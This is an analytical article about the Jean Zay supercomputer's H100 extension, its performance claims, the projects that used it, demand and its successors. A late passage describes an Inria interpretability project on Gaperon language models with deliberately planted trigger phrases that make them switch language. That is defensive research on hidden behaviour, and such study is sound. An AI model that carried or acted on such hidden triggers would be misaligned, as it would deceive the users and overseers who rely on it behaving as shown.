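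Simulation researchers lost the most, because many of their programs cannot run on GPUs. GENCI moved projects to Adastra, its machine at the CINES computing centre in Montpellier, where staff ran weekly training sessions for the newcomers. The retired CPU nodes had a peak of 2.6 petaflops, two-thirds of the 3.9 in Adastra's main CPU partition. Denis Veynante, who chairs the steering committee for computing and data at CNRS, called the researchers' concern "legitimate" but wrote that their work had continued without harm. CNRS is a shareholder in GENCI, and the researchers who had to move may have seen it differently.

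### Checking the official multipliers

When CNRS announced the award, it said that computing capacity would rise 3.5-fold in 64-bit arithmetic and 13-fold in the reduced or mixed precision used for AI. The first figure is slightly high, since the whole machine went from 36.85 to 125.9 petaflops, a factor of 3.4. By the inauguration, CNRS was describing the increase as fourfold. That is too high for the whole machine but about right for the GPU nodes alone, which went from 32.0 to 123.6 petaflops, a factor of 3.9. CNRS did not explain its calculation.

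As with the A100s, the 64-bit total for the H100s assumes that programs use Tensor Cores. Nvidia rates the H100 in its datasheet at 67 teraflops with them and 34 without. At 67 teraflops each, the 1,456 GPUs reach 97.6 petaflops, and the processors in their nodes add 2.3, for a total of 99.9 petaflops, which matches GENCI's figure.

Simulations that spend most of their time multiplying matrices can benefit from the speed of the 64-bit Tensor Cores, but many others cannot. If those cores are not counted, the whole machine's performance rose from about 32.5 petaflops to 73.8, which is 2.3 times as high.

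The 13-fold claim for AI is harder to justify, because with 16-bit arithmetic throughout, peak performance rose 3.8 times, from 476 petaflops to about 1,800. The H100s supply 1,441 petaflops of the new total, the V100s 229 and the A100s 130.

The factor of 13 probably comes from comparing the H100's highest advertised speed with the ordinary 16-bit speed of the older chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 3,958 teraflops for 8-bit numbers with "sparsity", a feature that skips half of the multiplications when two out of every four numbers in a model's tables are zero. At that speed, the H100s reach 5,763 petaflops, and the remaining older GPUs add 359, for a total of 6,122, or 12.9 times the old total. This is a reconstruction, as neither GENCI nor CNRS published the method. With 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, the increase would be only 6.8 times.

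Most training runs cannot use sparsity, because few of the numbers in a model are zero unless its developers force them to be. The H100 can train models in 8-bit arithmetic, but keeping the training stable takes extra care. For most AI researchers, 3.8 was therefore the more realistic figure in 2024, though teams able to train in 8 bits could hope for up to 6.8.

The gain was larger for training a single very large model. Such a run works best on identical GPUs, and before 2024 the best choice was the A100 partition, with 130 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 partition has 1,441 petaflops, about eleven times as much. The official multiplier is close to this ratio, though apparently by coincidence.

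### Measured speed and a worked example

The H100 partition entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 27th place in November 2024, with a result of 52.18 petaflops. The list ranks machines by LINPACK, a test of how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. By June 2026, the partition had fallen to 49th with the same result. These rankings cover only the H100 partition, and a 64-bit test is a poor guide to AI training.

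The measured speed is 52% of the peak in GENCI's figures and 73% of the lower peak that TOP500 gives, 71.42 petaflops. TOP500's peak is still well above the 52 petaflops the partition could reach without Tensor Cores, so TOP500 evidently counts them too but probably assumes a lower clock speed.

Training BLOOM took 118 days on 384 A100s and, by the standard estimate, about 3.9 × 10^23 operations. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the partition's 1,456 H100s would perform about 5.8 × 10^17 operations per second and finish the same training in 7.8 days, using some 270,000 GPU hours.

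The run in the example is about fifteen times faster because it uses 3.8 times as many GPUs, each has 3.2 times the peak speed, and they are assumed to run closer to that peak. BLOOM's training averaged only 32% of peak, and at that rate the run would take nearly ten days on the H100s. Either way, a single project would need the entire partition, which is normally shared among users.

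## Use, demand and limits of the enlarged machine, 2024 to 2026

### The Grand Challenges

Thirteen projects, nine of them led by companies, tried out the H100 partition from July 2024, according to GENCI's announcement that November. In its annual report for 2025, GENCI counts ten projects but describes nine. The descriptions leave out Hugging Face, H Company and the medical AI firm Owkin. They also seem to merge the entries for Qubit Pharmaceuticals and Sorbonne University, whose teams work together, which would account for the drop from thirteen to nine.

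The projects used 3.8 million H100 hours. The whole partition supplies only about 3.2 million in three months, so some projects must have continued after it opened to other users in October.

One of the largest was Lucie-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The French software company Linagora built it with OpenLLM-France, a group of companies and research bodies, to counter the English-language bias of most large models, according to GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025). Linagora trained it on 3 trillion tokens, first for educational material in French and later in four other European languages, using 512 GPUs over three months. The standard estimate for this training is 6 × 7 billion × 3 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. At 40% of peak speed, 512 H100s could do that in about a week. The GPUs therefore either ran far below that speed or were idle for much of the three months, which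 is not surprising on a machine still in its trial period.

AION-1 is a foundation model for astronomy with more than 3 billion parameters. François Lanusse of CNRS developed it with Polymathic AI, an international research group. It combines images, spectra (the light of an object split by wavelength) and physical measurements from several telescopes, whereas astronomers usually train a separate model for each kind of data and each task. A specialised encoder turns each kind of data into tokens labelled with its type and instrument. The model learns by predicting tokens hidden from it during training.

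The full training dataset was 120 terabytes. By November 2024, the team had trained the model on almost 500 billion tokens, by making ten passes through a set of 50 billion. GENCI calls it the largest AI model ever trained in astrophysics and says astronomers can adapt it to a new task in hours. But the training up to November 2024 took only about 7% as many operations as Lucie-7B's.

Researchers from the car-parts maker Valeo and Sorbonne University used the partition to train a driving model. Such models usually learn in a simulator, which misses much of the variety of real roads, or by imitating human drivers in recordings that are expensive to annotate. The Valeo team instead used more than 1,700 hours of unannotated dashcam videos from YouTube. They reasoned that a model that can predict how a video continues must have learned something about how vehicles move and people behave. The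 model has 1.2 billion parameters. GENCI (2026) calls its performance in dangerous situations competitive but gives no scores.

Several other projects used the GPUs for chemistry and biology. Jean-Philip Piquemal's group, which had simulated a coronavirus protein on the V100s in 2020, trained FeNNix-Bio1, a neural network that predicts the forces between atoms. The training data came from quantum-chemistry calculations, which are accurate but too slow for simulating large biological systems. An Inria team simulated more than 1.1 milliseconds of molecular motion across 700 systems, about 27 times as much as Piquemal's group had simulated in 2020. The team published the results as DynaRepo, a database that others can use to train models.

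### Strategic allocations and other large projects

Regular access spreads a grant over twelve months, which is awkward for training a large model. A team with 500,000 H100 hours could use only 57 GPUs if it ran them all year. Over three months, it could use 229 GPUs, or 16% of the partition. In 2024 GENCI therefore created strategic allocations, which provide hundreds of thousands of hours over two or three months. These cover only the H100s and are reserved for academic or industrial projects that GENCI considers important to national sovereignty or otherwise of strategic interest to France. Teams must contact GENCI before applying, and a strategic committee approves the grants.

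GENCI tested the idea on six projects from the regular calls before it had finished designing the selection process. It has described two of them. Linagora and its partners trained three more language models, with between 1 and 15 billion parameters. The start-up pyannoteAI trained a model for diarization, or working out who speaks when in a recording. The French government is adding the model to its staff's videoconferencing tool to help produce meeting minutes. GENCI says elsewhere that training pyannoteAI's latest models took "thousands of GPU hours", so it is unclear whether the company needed an exceptionally large grant.

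The largest single use of the H100s that GENCI has reported is by LightOn, a Paris company that sells generative AI to businesses and public bodies. In 2025 it used 800,000 H100 hours to train Scribe, now part of its commercial platform. Based on 16-bit peak speeds, this equals about 2.5 million A100 hours, more than twice as many as BLOOM's final training run used.

| Project | H100 hours | Share of the partition's yearly maximum |
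|---|---|---|
| LightOn, Scribe | 800,000 | 6.3% |
| Inria, DynaRepo and a related prediction model | 404,000 | 3.2% |
| University of Lorraine, ion channels in nerve cells | more than 400,000 | 3.1% |
| Gleamer, models for reading X-rays | 65,000 | 0.5% |
| Dragon LLM, language models for finance | 50,000 | 0.4% |

The yearly maximum is 1,456 GPUs × 8,760 hours, or about 12.8 million GPU hours. Maintenance and faults make the real supply somewhat smaller.

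### Who uses the machine

The number of AI projects a year rose from 72 in 2019 to more than 1,400 in 2024, according to CNRS. When the H100 partition opened, GENCI hoped to double the number from just over 1,000 in 2023. It had achieved most of that increase by 2025, when it counted 1,693 projects, but that count includes projects on Adastra.

Most of these projects are small. According to GENCI (2024), three-quarters of all applications to GENCI in 2023 were for dynamic access, and those projects used half of its GPU capacity. AI of all kinds used three-quarters of that capacity. By this measure, AI already dominated before the H100s arrived, and its share had hardly changed by 2025, when Inria put it at 76%.

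Companies ran 12% of the projects in 2025 and used 21% of the GPU hours. Between March and October 2025, they ran 14% of the AI projects with dynamic access (81 of 592) and 35% of the larger AI projects with regular access (28 of 81), according to GENCI's *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France* (2025).

GENCI also reports that companies used 70% of the hours on the H100s, "around 630,000 hours a year". The 630,000 figure cannot be right, because LightOn alone used 800,000 hours, and if 630,000 were 70% of the total, the partition would have been 93% idle.

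GENCI may have written "a year" where it meant "a month". Companies would then have used about 7.6 million H100 hours in 2025, and all users together 10.8 million, or 85% of the maximum, a realistic rate for a busy machine. This would also fit the 21% figure. All of GENCI's GPUs, including those outside Jean Zay, can supply about 47 million hours a year without conversion to V100 equivalents. At 85% use, 21% of that is 8.4 million hours, enough to cover the companies' 7.6 million on the H100s. This is a reconstruction, but it suggests that the 70% itself could be correct.

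If so, a partition bought partly to help French research now mainly serves companies, and some of the work ends up in products. That was one purpose of the 2023 investment, but it leaves academic researchers with less than a third of the H100 hours.

GENCI says that 2025 was the first year in which it granted more hours to "AI for science" than to research on AI itself. It defines AI for science as the work handled by its scientific committees other than the AI committee, yet the AI committee received 74 million of the nearly 100 million GPU hours granted to AI projects (both totals converted to V100 hours). The claim makes more sense if GENCI counted by subject, since physics, life sciences, health and the environment together make up 67% of AI projects, including many that the AI committee handles.

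France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the machine in 2023. In the passage that GENCI quotes, it called the purchase relevant and said it met a real need, based partly on a consultation of AI researchers. The review supports the original decision but predates the H100s. GENCI's own survey in 2025 found 99% of users satisfied, though a survey of users leaves out anyone who was turned away or went elsewhere.

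### How far demand exceeds supply

IDRIS's director wrote in GENCI's annual report that demand for the new extension was two to three times its capacity. CNRS wrote in its foreword to the same report that requests for Jean Zay were nearly five times capacity, and GENCI also gives a factor of five. But Marjorie Bertolus, who chairs GENCI's assessment committee, wrote that the vast majority of requests had been met.

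The gap appears much smaller in the national totals. Researchers requested 171 million GPU hours in 2025, up 22% from the 140 million that GENCI reported for 2024. GENCI granted AI projects nearly 100 million hours, which it says was 80% of the total, so it granted about 125 million in all. Requests were therefore about 1.4 times grants.

The factor of five could come from a mismatch of units. Jean Zay's 3,704 GPUs can supply 32 million hours a year, and the 171 million hours requested are 5.3 times that. But the requests are probably in V100 equivalents, in which an hour on an H100 counts as several hours, and they include requests for other machines. Or CNRS may have been describing only the most popular partition at its busiest. IDRIS's estimate is probably the best guide to competition for the H100s. It also fits Bertolus's account if teams that ask for H100s often receive fewer hours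 than they wanted, or are sent to older GPUs or Adastra.

The AI committee's projects used only 36 million of the 74 million hours granted to them, even though the machine was overcrowded. This is probably because many of the grants still had months to run. GENCI links the 74 million hours to projects that began during 2025, and grants last a year, so a project that started in July would be only halfway through by December. If projects start evenly through the year and use their hours at a steady rate, they will have used half of them by the end of the year. The actual share was 49%. Some teams surely ask for more hours than they need, or wait in queues, but these figures are not evidence of either.

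### Compared with frontier training

Jean Zay is large for a public research computer but small compared with the machines of the leading AI companies. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, eleven times as many as Jean Zay has, to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024. The training used 15.6 trillion tokens and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table shows how long Jean Zay's entire H100 partition would need for this and other training runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

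| Training run | Operations | Time on all 1,456 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B (2024) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 days |
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 7.8 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 27 years |

The Llama estimate is slightly optimistic. Meta reported that the real run took 30.8 million H100 hours, which would take Jean Zay 2.4 years. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The leading models of 2026 have probably taken even more computing, so a public project could not reproduce one on this machine even with exclusive use of it.

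At the same 40% of peak, a strategic allocation of 500,000 hours would still provide about 7 × 10^23 operations, almost twice BLOOM's total. That would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, or one with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion.

Adapting an existing model takes less computing time than training one from scratch. Dragon LLM, a French company, took five openly available models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and trained them further on more than 2 million documents and conversations, just over half of them financial. It used 50,000 H100 hours, 50,000 A100 hours and 10,000 V100 hours. The adapted models did up to 50% better than the originals on financial tasks, with the largest gains in the smaller models, and lost little of their general ability.

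Research on how models work, including safety research, also needs far less computing than frontier training. In one project, Inria's ALMAnaCH team uses Dalia, IDRIS's small AI machine, to study its own Gaperon language models, which have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The team trains sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal signals into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept a person can recognise.

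Gaperon suits this work because Inria built in trigger phrases that make the models switch to another language. Researchers therefore know what hidden behaviour to look for, which they don't in most models, and can check whether the autoencoders reveal the mechanism behind it. The project was due to run for three months, until early 2026, and GENCI (2025) presented it as a way to make open models more transparent and safer. Success would support the method, though a trigger that developers planted may be easier to find than behaviour that arose by itself during training.

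### Dalia, Alice Recoque and the oldest partitions

Dalia went into service in autumn 2025 with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. GENCI says each has 2.5 times the training performance of the previous generation, so the whole machine is equivalent to about 180 H100s, or 12% of Jean Zay's H100 partition. Its main advantage is the very fast network connecting all 72 GPUs, which gives them about 13 terabytes of shared memory. Teams can therefore divide a model's layers much more finely than on the four-GPU H100 nodes.

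GENCI also expects Dalia, using 4-bit numbers, to generate text up to 30 times as fast as H100 systems. GENCI installed the machine as part of CLUSSTER, a project to offer public and private computing through a single cloud portal. The portal will not open in 2026, because none of the private partners wanted to market it. Researchers can still apply for time on Dalia through GENCI's usual website.

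A much larger increase will come from Alice Recoque, a European supercomputer at the CEA's computing centre south of Paris. It should exceed 1,000 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, about eight times Jean Zay's peak. It will cost €554 million, including five years of operation. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, is paying half, and a consortium of France, the Netherlands and Greece is paying the rest, so French researchers will have to share the machine. GENCI planned for installation to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and service at the end of 2027. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), published in November, still gives 2027.

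Alice Recoque will use AMD's GPUs, so some teams will have to adapt programs they wrote for Jean Zay's Nvidia chips. To help them prepare, GENCI plans to install a rack of AMD's new Helios system in Montpellier, according to its *Newsletter numéro 4* (2026). GENCI is also expanding Adastra from 112 to 448 AMD MI300A chips, which combine a processor and a GPU.

Neither project replaces the oldest parts of Jean Zay. In GENCI's annual report, published in June 2026, CNRS said that preparing to replace the partitions installed in 2019 was essential but that the budget was "highly uncertain". GENCI's technology specialists are studying what a successor, "Jean Zay Next", might need. But the agency's list of plans for 2026 does not include buying one, and in its news up to 19 September it announced neither a tender nor funding.

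The remaining V100s make up half of Jean Zay's GPUs but provide only 13% of its 16-bit peak. They can draw about 550 kilowatts. The same power could run some 785 H100s, which together would be 3.4 times as fast as the V100s, so replacing them would add capacity for AI without a larger power supply. Simulation researchers have more to lose from a delay, because the partitions due for replacement also include Jean Zay's last 720 CPU nodes. The H100 extension took sixteen months from the president's announcement to general use, with the funding already promised. On the same schedule, a replacement approved in January 2027 would open in May 2028, when the oldest nodes will be nearly nine years old.
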